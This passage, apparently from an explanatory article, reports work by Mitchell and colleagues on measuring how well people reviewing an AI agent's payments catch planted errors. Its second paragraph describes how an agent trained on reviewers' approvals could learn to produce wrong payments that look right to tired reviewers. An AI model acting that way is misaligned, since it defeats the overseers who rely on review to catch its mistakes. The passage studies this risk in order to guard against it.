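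Timing data is useful for deciding when to plant more errors. If reviews become much shorter in March, a company can plant extra errors in April and see whether the catch rate has fallen. If the rate is unchanged, the reviewers have simply become faster. When it has fallen, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or more training.

The catch rate also matters if the developer uses people's approvals to train the agent. With a catch rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 2%, reviewers would approve 16 of the 20 wrong payments each month, and only about four of the 44 payments they refused would be wrong. An agent trained on those decisions could learn to produce payments that look right to a tired reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues therefore argue that developers should check approvals against an independent measure of oversight before training on them. Planted errors could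 provide that measure.
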